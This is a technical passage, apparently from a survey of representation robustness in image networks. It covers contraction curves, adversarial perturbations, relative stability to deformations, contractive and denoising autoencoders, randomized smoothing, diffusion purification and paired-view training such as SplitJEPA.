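The Jacobian describes only the effect of very small perturbations. Suppose an output stays constant up to a distance of 1 from each genuine image and then jumps by 2. Its Jacobian is 0 at every genuine image, but a perturbation slightly longer than 1 produces the jump.

Rifai and colleagues introduced contraction curves to measure how a representation responds to larger perturbations. They took a validation image, drew random points on a sphere of radius r around it, and divided the distance between the image's representation and each point's representation by r. The curve plots this ratio, averaged over many images, against r. In the invented example, the ratio is 0 when r is below 1, jumps to 2 just above that, and falls to 0.5 at r = 4.

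For most of the autoencoders, the ratio fell steadily with distance because more units saturated. For the contractive autoencoder, it rose at first and peaked at about the largest distance between two training examples. Its representation was therefore flattest near genuine images. This is a better sign than a low ratio everywhere, which shrinking all the outputs would also produce. Stacking a second contractive layer on the first extended the flat region.

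Because the points on the sphere are random, these curves mainly describe directions normal to the data manifold. Plotting pairs of real images from one class by the distance between them gives a corresponding curve for within-class variation.

One can also compute the ratio for each part of a network. *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (2026) does this for a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses attention modules to combine information across them. The attention modules had the highest ratios, while the normalisation layers had ratios below 1. A low ratio in one part therefore doesn't show that the whole encoder contracts its input.

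### Worst-case perturbations

The search for the change δ that moves a representation furthest works like the on-manifold attack described earlier, but adjusts the pixels directly instead of a decoder's code. It follows the gradient of the squared distance between the representations of the original and changed images, and shortens δ whenever it exceeds the size limit. The search must start from a small random δ because the distance is at its minimum at δ = 0, so the gradient there is zero.

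To attack a classifier's prediction, one perturbs the input using the gradient of the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many.

The attack may find a misclassified handwriting style instead of an off-manifold weakness, so one should check how much of δ lies in the tangent plane. This share, ‖Tᵀδ‖²/‖δ‖², is 1.9 percent for random noise. If it is much higher for an attack, say 30 percent, one should rerun the attack and remove the tangent part of δ after every step. If the attack still succeeds, the weakness is off the manifold. For longer perturbations, the tangent plane may no longer follow the manifold, so one should also look for a genuine image close to the attacked one and ask people whether the label has changed.

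For small perturbations, the singular values predict the gap between the worst case and the average. The factor of 28 given earlier for a single score becomes 28/√k if k singular values are equal and the rest are 0, so it falls to 3.5 with 64 equally sensitive directions.

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, partly because the network's gradients may fail to guide the search to nearby errors, a problem called gradient masking.

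### When the average and the worst case disagree

One change to a network can improve its average case and damage its worst case. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, demonstrated this by controlling how strongly individual units specialise in one class. If μ is a unit's average output for its favourite class and ν its average output for all the others, its class selectivity is

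(μ − ν) / (μ + ν).

A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They added the average selectivity to the training loss, with an adjustable weight that made training either encourage or discourage selectivity. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, repeating each setting 5 or 20 times.

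Discouraging selectivity improved average-case robustness, measured on images with standard corruptions such as noise and blur. It raised one network's accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images from 13.5 to 17 percent, with gains for all 15 types of corruption. However, it made the networks more vulnerable to worst-case perturbations, generated using FGSM and PGD with a limit of 16/255 per pixel. Encouraging selectivity made them more resistant to these attacks, and gradient masking did not fully explain that resistance.

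The relation also held in reverse. Training on mixtures of randomly altered images lowered selectivity, and training on PGD attacks raised it. A developer could therefore present either network as the robust one by choosing which kind of test to report.

The networks with low selectivity also had Jacobians with larger norms, yet they classified corrupted images more accurately. The norm predicts how far small random noise moves the output, but accuracy also depends on how far the output can move before the prediction changes, and corruptions are neither tiny nor random in direction. Measuring the Jacobian therefore cannot replace testing on the corruptions expected in use.

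Leavitt and Morcos compared average and worst cases but did not measure how far either kind of change moved images off the manifold. That distance varies among the corrupted images, since some resemble ordinary bad photographs.

### Blur, pixelation and compression

In *DRIFT*, Ameta, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of AI-generated images only on real photographs, and had to decide which such changes to treat as on or off the manifold. They assume that mild blur, mild JPEG compression and slight brightness changes keep a photograph approximately on the manifold of real images, because cameras and websites produce the same effects. They treat strong blur, heavy compression and pixelation as off the manifold.

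This is a modelling assumption, and the boundary between mild and strong is disputable. Out-of-focus and heavily compressed photographs are genuine images in a collection gathered from the web, but in a set of clean scans such as MNIST, even light compression produces patterns that no example contains. If tangent directions are estimated from sharp images, blur will look perpendicular to the manifold because the sample contains no blurred ones. The specification's manifold entry should therefore specify which of these changes count as genuine, and up to what strength.

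Results for one edit may not carry over to another. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP and DINOv2, an encoder Meta trained on unlabeled images. They applied each edit at five strengths and found the smallest ball containing all the resulting representations, which have length 1. A radius of 0 means the edit has no effect, and the maximum radius is 1.

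| Edit of ImageNet pictures | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.084 | 0.038 |
| Defocus blur | 0.108 | 0.146 |

When the models had the same architecture and size, DINOv2 was more robust to compression and CLIP was more robust to blur. Averaging the results for the two edits would hide this difference.

### Comparing whole patterns of sensitivity

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, compare the sensitivity of two models over many directions at once. For each model, they average over images the matrix

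G = (JP)ᵀ(JP),

where J is the Jacobian and the columns of P are k chosen directions. For any direction v of length 1 within that set, vᵀGv is the average squared response to a unit step along v. The matrix therefore records the response to every combination of the chosen directions.

Their similarity score for two models, with matrices G₁ and G₂, is

exp(−‖log(G₁^(−1/2) G₂ G₁^(−1/2))‖ / √k),

where log is the matrix logarithm and the double bars mean the Frobenius norm. A small addition to each matrix prevents division by zero. Identical matrices score 1.

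Consider three invented models with one tangent and one normal direction.

| Model | Squared response, tangent | Squared response, normal | Similarity to model 1 | Similarity after equalising total sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

Model 2 has the opposite pattern to model 1, while model 3 has model 1's pattern with every response doubled. Both have a full score of 0.25. Dividing each matrix by its total sensitivity, as Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani also do, distinguishes the two models.

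They used the method to compare ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with networks of the same design trained by three adversarial methods. They found the smooth image deformations to which the two groups differed most in average sensitivity, then tested them on new images and networks. The score for how well the deformations separated the groups was between 0.99 and 1.22 when comparing ordinary with adversarially trained networks, but only 0.28 when comparing two of the adversarial methods with each other. Adversarial training had therefore also changed how the networks responded to deformations.

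The comparison depends on the set of directions P, and two models can agree on one set but not on another. A fixed set of pixel directions describes handwriting poorly, because the tangent directions differ from one digit to the next. The method can instead use coordinates such as angle and size, which correspond to the right pixel changes at each image. It still describes only small changes, and because it averages over images, it can miss a weakness that affects only a few of them.

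### Relative stability to smooth deformations

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, compared the two kinds of sensitivity by dividing a network's response to smooth deformations by its response to noise of the same size. A diffeomorphism is a smooth deformation that can be undone, such as gently stretching a picture printed on rubber. These deformations stand in for within-class variation because a slightly stretched picture of a cat still shows a cat.

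To generate typical deformations, they moved every point of the image by a random sum of waves. With u and v as the horizontal and vertical positions, both between 0 and 1, the horizontal displacement is

τ = Σ Cᵢⱼ sin(iπu) sin(jπv),

where i and j are positive whole numbers with i² + j² ≤ c². Each Cᵢⱼ is a Gaussian random number with mean 0 and variance T/(i² + j²). The vertical displacement is an independent sum of the same form. All the waves are 0 at the edges, so the frame stays in place. The number c excludes fine ripples, and T, which the paper calls a temperature, sets the strength. Among all distributions with the same average amount of distortion, this is the most random.

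The main results use c = 3 and a typical displacement of one pixel. This value of c leaves only four waves in each sum, with (i, j) equal to (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2). For a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, a one-pixel displacement requires T to be about 0.0019. If T is above roughly 0.013, the deformation could fold the image over itself. Displacements much smaller than a pixel are also unsuitable, because the result depends on how the software interpolates between pixels.

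Relative stability is

R = median ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² / median ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²,

where f is the network's output, τx is the deformed image and η is noise in a random direction. Despite the name, a low value means that the network is stable to deformations relative to noise. Srinivas and colleagues' ratio, by contrast, compares the response to normal noise with the response to all noise.

The length of η equals the average pixel distance between the deformed and original images. Without this matching, R would depend on an arbitrary choice of noise size. Where the response is proportional to the size of the noise, doubling the noise quadruples the denominator and cuts R to a quarter.

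Before training, R was about 1 for every architecture and data set tested, so the networks responded about equally to deformations and noise. After training, R was usually between 0.01 and 0.1 in ResNets and EfficientNets, which were strong architectures at the time, and it fell steadily from layer to layer. In a simple fully connected network, training raised R above 1. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, reports more generally that such networks can fail to learn invariance to smooth deformations.

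Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between R and test error was 0.97, calculated on logarithms, and the error followed

error ≈ 0.2 × √R.

The next table gives the correlations of test error with the deformation response D, the noise response G, and their ratio R = D/G. D and G are each divided by the typical difference between two images.

| Data set | Deformation response D | Noise response G | Relative stability R |
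|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| MNIST | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |

R predicted the error better than the deformation response alone on CIFAR-10, where its advantage was largest, and slightly better on MNIST and Tiny ImageNet. On SVHN it did worse.

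### Accuracy and sensitivity to noise

The negative correlations in the third column mean that the more accurate networks were more sensitive to noise. Petrini and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave one architecture more training data. Stability to noise fell in both architectures they examined this way and on all three data sets. The response to deformations rose in some cases and fell in others, but its ratio to the noise response fell consistently once the training set exceeded about 1,000 images.

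They suggest that an accurate classifier's output must change steeply near the boundary between classes. A network that is invariant to deformations can use a few examples to learn where its output should change steeply, and extend that steep region along the whole boundary. This improves accuracy but also increases the average response to noise.

*How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues, 2022) identified a more specific mechanism. Image networks often become insensitive to small movements by pooling, or averaging over neighbouring positions. This averaging doesn't cancel noise, because the networks first set negative values to 0. Suppose the noise at each of 100 positions is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average of the 100 values is typically within about 0.1 of zero. If the negative values are set to 0 first,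 the average is about 0.5, and further averaging doesn't remove it.

They analysed the effect in artificial images with two bright pixels, where the task was to judge the distance between them. Doubling the width of the region that a unit averages over doubled the relative response to noise but cut the response to deformations to a quarter, or to a half in networks that also reduced the resolution at each layer. Wider averaging thus made the network more stable to deformations but less stable to noise. The correlations between error and both kinds of response persisted when the CIFAR-10 training images contained some noise, so clean training data did not fully explain them.

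Networks can learn to pool without pooling layers. *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (2018) found that networks with and without these layers were similarly sensitive to deformations by the end of training. In the networks with pooling layers, sensitivity rose during training, which is consistent with the mixed results for the deformation response on its own.

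### Using relative stability to judge a network

Suppose a CIFAR-10 network has a deformation response of 0.02 and a noise response of 0.5. Its relative stability is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and the formula predicts an error of 0.2 × √0.04 = 0.04, or 4 percent.

Halving both responses leaves the ratio at 0.04 (0.01/0.25), so the predicted error doesn't change. But a network with the halved responses is twice as stable by both measures, which matters to someone who uses the representation to compare images. Doubling only the noise response, from 0.5 to 1, lowers the predicted error to 2.8 percent, so a developer who selected networks by R alone could favour one that is less robust to noise. Researchers should report the two responses separately and add the ratio.

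As with invariance, robustness measured at the output may not hold for the representation. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which altering only the part of a representation that the classifier ignores changed the measured invariance and effective rank but left every class score exactly the same.

A correlation across architectures does not show that lowering R would reduce a given network's error. The 15 architectures differed in depth, size and design, and the most accurate had first been trained on ImageNet, so a common cause could have both lowered R and raised accuracy. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) offers a possible common cause. In its artificial data, small features combine into larger ones, and different features can have the same meaning. Networks became insensitive to deformations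 as they learned this hierarchy, which they also needed to learn to solve the task.

An experiment would have to change R while holding other causes fixed. Petrini and colleagues came closest when they added deformed images to the training data of one architecture, but this changed R only slightly.

No one appears to have published a replication on current architectures in 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence is Liu and colleagues' study of CLIP and DINOv2, in which the image edits included Gaussian noise and an elastic distortion. The distortion lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 68.4 to 63.5 percent, and the noise lowered it to 66.0 percent. We can't calculate relative stability from these figures because the two edits were not matched in pixel distance.

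Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy fell roughly linearly the further an edit moved an image's representation. This does not conflict with the finding that networks with a greater response to noise are more accurate, because Liu and colleagues compared images within one model, while Petrini and colleagues compared whole networks. Measuring noise response can therefore help identify the images on which a model is likely to fail, even if it is a poor guide to which of two models is more accurate.

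## Training for each kind of insensitivity

Ordinary training only partly determines how an encoder responds to changes in directions normal to the data manifold, and it does not remove style variation that leaves the answer unchanged. To get either kind of insensitivity, a developer has to add a penalty, altered inputs, or pairs of inputs that should share a representation, and this choice determines which directions the encoder ignores.

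### Contractive autoencoders

The contractive autoencoder that Rifai and colleagues introduced in 2011 is the clearest case of training against normal directions. It minimises

Σ L(x, g(f(x))) + λ‖J(x)‖²,

where f is the encoder, g is the decoder, L measures the difference between an image and its reconstruction, ‖J(x)‖ is the norm of the encoder's Jacobian and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum runs over the training images, which need no labels.

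On its own, the contraction penalty would produce a constant representation. The reconstruction term keeps the representation sensitive to changes along the directions in which the data vary, so the contraction remains mostly in directions normal to the data manifold.

A linear example shows the balance. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 in a tangent direction and 0.01, from scanner noise, in a normal direction. In each direction the encoder multiplies the input by a weight w, and the decoder multiplies the result by w again. For a direction with variance v, the average loss is

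v(1 − w²)² + λw².

The minimum is at w² = 1 − λ/(2v), or at w = 0 if that expression is negative. With λ = 0.1, the weight is 0.97 in the tangent direction and 0 in the normal direction. The encoder drops every direction with a variance below λ/2, here 0.05, even if it represents a real but rare feature of handwriting.

The encoder and decoder have to share weights or be constrained in some other way. Otherwise the encoder could multiply everything by 0.001 and the decoder by 1,000, which would make the penalty tiny without making the encoder ignore anything.

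The contractive autoencoder outperformed a plain one on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 as well as on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, its classifier error was 47.86 percent, compared with 55.47 percent for the plain autoencoder. Rifai and colleagues measured the Jacobian norms before retraining the encoder with labels and measured the errors afterwards, so the small norms do not describe the final classifiers.

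The method did worse on MNIST digits with random background noise, where a two-layer contractive network had an error of 10.90 percent, compared with 6.73 percent for three stacked restricted Boltzmann machines, an older kind of generative network. Contraction removes only variation that is absent from the training data. It probably did worse here because every image in this collection contains noise, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct it.

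### Denoising autoencoders

A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted image and learns to reconstruct the clean original. The usual corruptions are Gaussian noise and setting randomly chosen pixels to 0. In the linear example, Gaussian noise of variance σ² changes the loss to

v(1 − w²)² + σ²w⁴,

which is smallest at w² = v/(v + σ²). The next table compares the encoder's weight w under the three kinds of training.

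| Training | Tangent direction (variance 1) | Normal direction (variance 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 1 | 1 |
| Denoising, σ² = 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Contractive, λ = 0.1 | 0.97 | 0 |

When the input changes in the normal direction, the denoising autoencoder's reconstruction changes by only w² = 0.17 times as much, but its representation still changes by 0.41 times as much. Rifai and colleagues make the general point that denoising makes the reconstruction robust, and that this robustness comes partly from the encoder and partly from the decoder. They expected the contractive autoencoder to be better when only the encoder is kept.

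Their results support this more strongly on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Denoising with Gaussian noise gave 1.18 percent error on MNIST, nearly the same as the 1.14 percent for contraction, but 54.81 percent on CIFAR-10. Corrupting the images by deleting pixels instead was worse on MNIST, at 1.57 percent, but better on CIFAR-10, at 49.03 percent.

### Noise as a penalty on derivatives

Adding noise to the inputs of any network during training has nearly the same effect as penalising its derivatives. Let z be the network's output, y the target and δ a small noise vector with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ, which records the variance of the noise in every direction. The noise changes the output by about Jδ, where J is now the Jacobian of the output, so the squared error becomes

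‖y − z − Jδ‖² = ‖y − z‖² − 2(y − z)ᵀJδ + ‖Jδ‖².

Averaging over the noise removes the middle term and turns the last term into Tr(JΣJᵀ), the average squared response to the noise. If the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, this term is σ²‖J‖², the contractive penalty applied to the output.

This derivation leaves out the network's curvature. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (Ballyk, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing term and shows that it becomes negligible when the network is nearly linear along the noise directions or when its predictions are nearly correct. The equivalence should therefore hold more closely late in training. It is exact for a linear estimator, as *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (2023) points out. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) classes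 the penalty as a form of Tikhonov regularisation, an older technique that favours smooth functions.

A first-derivative penalty controls the response only close to each training image. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) computes the Jacobian penalty at noisy inputs. To a good approximation, this also penalises second derivatives without the heavy computation they would require, so the Jacobian stays small further from the data.

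The noise covariance Σ determines which kind of insensitivity training produces. Encoders A and B from the two-pixel example have the Jacobians (3, 4) and (4, −3). Noise with a variance of 0.01 in every direction adds 0.25 to the loss of both. Noise with the same variance in only the normal direction adds 0 for A and 0.25 for B, while noise in only the tangent direction adds 0.25 for A and 0 for B.

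### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces random noise with the most damaging change that a search can find. It minimises the average over training images of

max loss(f(x + δ), y), taken over all δ no longer than ε.

For small ε, the worst perturbation δ points along the gradient of the loss and raises the loss by about ε times the gradient's length. Training therefore shrinks the gradient whatever its direction, because the formula allows δ to point in any direction, including those tangent to the manifold. Searching over a decoder's codes instead of over δ gives on-manifold adversarial training, which the next section covers.

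Searching for adversarial examples with ten steps per image means that each training update takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one. Adversarial training also doesn't guarantee robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, called it the most successful empirical defence of its time, but noted that one can usually say only that a particular attack failed. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, wrote that most versions protect only against the kind of attack used in training.

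### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an input described earlier, provides such a guarantee. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the top class has probability at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, no change shorter than

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.53. The network has to classify noisy images well for this to be useful, so developers usually train it on noisy images too.

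More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues reported these figures for ImageNet in 2019.

| Noise σ | Accuracy without an attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 percent | 49 percent at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57 percent | 37 percent at radius 1 |
| 1.00 | 44 percent | 12 percent at radius 3 |

A radius of 1 is small for a photograph, since it allows an attacker to change 1,000 pixel values by only about 8 of the 255 brightness levels each. The guarantee also covers only the final answer, so the representations of the noisy copies may be scattered widely.

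Many noisy copies look nothing like genuine images, but discarding the implausible ones before counting can invalidate the certificate, as Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*. In their simplest example, the input is one number, the classes are "negative" and "positive", σ is 1, and the system keeps only copies further than 1 from zero. At the input −0.1, 18.4 percent of all copies fall below −1 and 13.6 percent above 1, so 57.6 percent of the remaining copies are negative. Putting that percentage into the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

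The error comes from dividing by the share of copies kept, which changes as the input moves. Using the shares of all copies, 18.4 and 13.6 percent, gives exactly 0.1. Repairing implausible copies instead of discarding them also preserves the ordinary guarantee, because the repair then counts as part of the classifier. Khilji and colleagues found label changes inside the supposedly safe radius of a published filter, so the problem also occurs outside constructed examples.

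### Cleaning an input with a diffusion model

Purification removes a perturbation before the classifier receives the image. The method of Nie and colleagues, DiffPure, has two steps.

1. Mix the image x with Gaussian noise ε, giving √α·x + √(1 − α)·ε, where a smaller α means more noise.
2. Run a diffusion model from that noise level back to a clean image, and classify the result.

With α = 0.8, a perturbation of 0.03 per pixel shrinks to 0.027, while the added noise has a typical size of 0.45. The diffusion model then removes both, because neither resembles anything in its training images. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as noise increases, but their bound on the distance between the cleaned image and the original contains terms that grow with the noise. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes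 the same tradeoff, in which too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much removes the meaning of the image.

In 2022, DiffPure classified up to 5.44 percentage points more attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly than the best adversarial training, and up to 7.68 points more on ImageNet. It does not require retraining the classifier, but it runs a diffusion model many times for every input. These early figures were too favourable, because *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that stronger attacks built specifically for diffusion-based purification succeeded.

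Purification moves an input mainly in directions normal to the data manifold. A slanted 7 is already a genuine image, so a purifier that works well leaves it slanted. Purification therefore adds no invariance to variation in handwriting, and it offers little protection against on-manifold adversarial examples.

### Noise in chosen directions

Someone has to specify which variation in real data a representation should ignore, because unlabeled images of 7s contain no information that slant is irrelevant. One way to specify it is to place the variance in Σ along the directions the representation should ignore.

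Ballyk and colleagues studied recordings of the brain's magnetic field made while a person imagined digits. Eye movements and heartbeats disturb every genuine recording, so they are within-class variation. The researchers used a statistical method to separate these disturbances from the rest of the signal. They then took disturbances from randomly chosen trials, scaled them to realistic sizes, and added them to cleaned recordings. Together with averaging over ten trials, this raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, to 77.6 percent. All 12,000 trials came from one person, so the gain may differ for others.

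Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, added noise inside the network. They trained a small image network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and compared its second-layer outputs for clean and altered copies of the same images. They used the covariance of the differences to shape the noise. They then froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest on clean images, with the shaped noise added at the second layer. They aimed to add the most noise in directions that do not affect the class. The table gives accuracy on altered test images.

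| Alteration | Shaped noise | Equal noise in all directions | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Rotation | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Black square over part of the image | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Both kinds of noise had the same total variance, so the gains come from the direction of the noise. For most natural alterations, noise shaped by a different alteration helped little or not at all. Noise shaped by one adversarial attack did help against others, but adversarial training worked better, with an accuracy of 0.74 under a PGD attack compared with 0.57 for shaped noise. More noise also lowered accuracy on clean images, which Preble and colleagues take as a sign that they have not found the ideal noise shape.

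The method needs altered copies of the training images, which could instead be used directly as training data. The study does not compare the two approaches for natural alterations. Because the early layers were frozen, the second-layer representation is as sensitive to blur as before. Only the later layers learned to tolerate the shifts that blur causes in it.

### Augmentation and tangent propagation

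Augmentation, which means training on transformed copies with unchanged labels, is the simplest way to teach a known invariance. It can cover large changes, such as a rotation of 15 degrees, and requires only a program that makes the copies. As Zaidi and colleagues' experiments showed, the copies should come from every category, or the network may use the transformation to predict the label.

Tangent propagation applies the same knowledge through derivatives. If T is a tangent vector at the image x, such as the one for rotation, Simard and colleagues add the penalty

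μ Σ ‖J(x)T‖²

to the ordinary loss, where J is the Jacobian of the classifier's output and the sum runs over images and tangent vectors. This is the noise penalty for a special choice of Σ. Adding small random multiples of T to an image, with variance σ², gives Σ = σ²TTᵀ and an extra loss of σ²‖JT‖².

Each tangent vector requires one additional forward and backward pass per image. A few vectors cover many transformations, since a network that does not respond to small horizontal or vertical shifts does not respond to small diagonal ones either. Simard and colleagues recommend cycling through the tangent vectors, using one per image, because this makes learning faster than using all of them on every image.

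One experiment compared augmentation with tangent propagation on an artificial function with three flat regions. Augmentation used nine training points, three for each region. Tangent propagation used three points and required the slope to be 0 at each. It converged after 1,300 rounds of training, compared with 8,000 for augmentation, and was about ten times faster overall. The function had a single input, so this result is weak evidence about the speed-up on images.

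The penalty acts only on small changes, so it does not make a 6 indistinguishable from a 9. But a network can satisfy the penalty at every training image and still fail when an image is rotated by 10 degrees. Because the constraint is strong, a network with too little capacity will not benefit from it.

### Removing a named attribute

Lighting in a photograph of a face is hard to express as a few tangent vectors, but easy to label. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, use such labels to train three networks together. The encoder computes a representation h, a predictor estimates the target y from h, and a discriminator tries to recover the attribute s from h. Training adjusts the discriminator to maximise, and the encoder and predictor to minimise, the average of

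γ log q_D(s | h) − log q_M(y | h),

where q_D and q_M are the probabilities that the discriminator and predictor assign to the correct values, and γ sets the weight on removing s. "Adversarial" refers here to the opposed aims of the networks, not to perturbed inputs.

One test of the method used photographs of 38 people under five lighting conditions. A simple classifier working on the raw pixels identified the lighting with an accuracy of 0.96 and the person with 0.78. With the learned representation, the accuracies were 0.57 and 0.89. Lighting became harder to identify, but guessing would score only 0.20 if the five conditions were equally common, so the representation may still have contained a good deal of information about lighting. Part of the gain in identifying people may come from using a stronger network. In a translation experiment, which better isolates the discriminator's effect,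 removing the discriminator lowered the French-to-English quality score from 36.1 to 35.3.

The encoder also takes s as an input, so this version requires the attribute to be known at inference. The discriminator is in effect a style probe used during training, and a different probe may still recover the attribute from the finished representation.

In principle, removing the attribute does not reduce accuracy if the attribute is independent of the target, as lighting is independent of identity. If age is related to savings in a bank's data, removing age also removes information that helps predict savings, and γ determines how much accuracy the developer gives up.

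### Paired views

Contrastive learning needs neither class labels nor attribute labels. It trains an encoder to give similar representations to two views of the same thing and different representations to views of different things. Related joint-embedding methods do not compare views of different things, so they need another way to stop the encoder from giving every input the same representation. For example, some add a loss term that keeps the variance of the representations from falling.

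Training removes from the representation whatever differs between the paired views, so the choice of pairs determines what the representation is invariant to. The table shows this for handwriting, assuming training succeeds.

| Paired images | What the encoder learns to ignore | What it can keep |
|---|---|---|
| A 7 and the same 7 with speckle | Speckle | Digit, writer, slant |
| A 7 and the same 7 with more slant | Slant | Digit, stroke width |
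| Two 7s by one writer | Differences among that writer's 7s | Digit, writer |
| Two 7s by different writers | Handwriting | Digit |
| A 7 and a 3 by one writer | Digit | Writer |

The mail sorter needs the fourth kind of pair, and the handwriting examiner needs the last. The same training procedure produces off-manifold robustness with the first kind of pair and invariance with the others.

*SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also states that every direction of the unwanted variation must change in at least one pair. If slant and stroke width always increase by the same amount from one view to the other, slant minus stroke width is the same in both views of every pair, and the encoder can keep it. Adding pairs in which only the slant changes would solve this problem.

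### The Manifold Tangent Classifier

Contractive training makes an encoder most sensitive to directions tangent to the data manifold, but a digit classifier should be insensitive to most of them. The Manifold Tangent Classifier (Rifai et al., 2011) combines these apparently conflicting aims by using a contractive encoder to find the tangents, then training the classifier to be insensitive to them. Training has three steps.

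1. Train a stack of contractive autoencoder layers on unlabeled images. An extra penalty, γ‖J(x) − J(x + ε)‖² averaged over small random ε, keeps the Jacobian similar at neighbouring points.
2. At each training image, extract the tangents from the top layer's Jacobian, as described earlier, and store them.
3. Add an output layer and train the whole network with labels, including the tangent propagation penalty for the stored directions.

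The stored tangents stay fixed during the third step, while the encoder that supplied them changes. Nobody has to list the transformations by hand, which matters most for data that has no obvious transformations. For news stories represented by word counts, the tangents corresponded to adding or removing similar words.

The next table gives MNIST test errors for networks with the same contractive training, with and without the tangent penalty.

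| Labeled images | Without tangent penalty | With tangent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.47 percent | 12.03 percent |
| 600 | 6.3 percent | 5.13 percent |
| 1,000 | 4.77 percent | 3.64 percent |
| 3,000 | 3.22 percent | 2.57 percent |
| All | 1.04 percent | 0.81 percent |

With all the labels, the tangent penalty reduced mistakes on 10,000 test images from 104 to 81. Some of that difference could be luck, but the penalty helped for every number of labels tested. With 100 labels, most of the improvement came from the unlabeled images. An ordinary neural network had an error of 25.81 percent. Contractive training lowered it by about 12 percentage points, and the tangent penalty lowered it by less than 2 more.

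Rifai and colleagues measured the finished classifier's accuracy but not its response to noise, so these results do not show whether the off-manifold robustness from the first step remains after the third. The method also depends on the classes lying on separate manifolds. If a stored direction leads from one class to another, the penalty discourages the output from changing along that direction, even though it should.

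### Keeping the invariant and variable parts separate

The information that an invariant encoder discards is lost to every later task. A postal service that trained a highly invariant digit reader would have to train a new model to detect forged addresses. Hua and colleagues give an example from robotics, where a change of camera position is irrelevant to recognising an object but is what a system must measure to estimate the viewpoint.

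SplitJEPA, published in October 2026, divides the representation into an invariant block and a variable block. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which learns by predicting one representation from another and has no decoder. Its loss has three parts.

- A prediction term makes the whole representation of one moment predictive of the next, so that both blocks retain information about the scene.
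- A consistency term requires matched pairs to agree, but only in the invariant block.
- A variance term prevents the representation from becoming constant.

Hua and colleagues proved that this separates the two kinds of information if the underlying factors follow a particular Gaussian process, the block sizes are known and the pairs meet the condition on variation. Prediction recovers all the factors up to a rotation, which may still mix the blocks, and the matched pairs then fix the rotation. If the invariant block differs between paired views by an average squared distance of e, and the mean squared change between those views is at least m in every unwanted direction, leakage into the block is at most √(e/m). With e = 0.01, this limit is 0.1 if m = 1 but 0.5 if m = 0.04, so weak variation in a single direction can allow much more leakage.

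In an artificial test with four factors of each kind, adding SplitJEPA's matched-pair step to the same encoder raised block purity, which is 1 when the blocks do not mix at all, from 0.964 to 0.9999. Because the starting value was already high, a second test with stronger mixing is more informative. In that test, the step raised purity from 0.694 to 0.9999, although both versions held the same total information. Pairing inputs at random gave a purity of 0.675.

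In the robot experiments, simulated arms learned each task from 800 demonstrations. The matched pairs included views of the same scene from two cameras. For the pushing task, the table gives the share of attempts that brought a cube within 10 centimetres of its goal.

| Input to the robot's controller | Normal conditions | Camera turned 10 degrees | Camera turned and lights dimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
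| Raw images | 98.0 percent | 12.8 percent | 12.7 percent |
| Joint embedding without separate blocks | 67.3 percent | 25.0 percent | 28.7 percent |
| Invariant block only | 99.3 percent | 71.5 percent | 64.5 percent |
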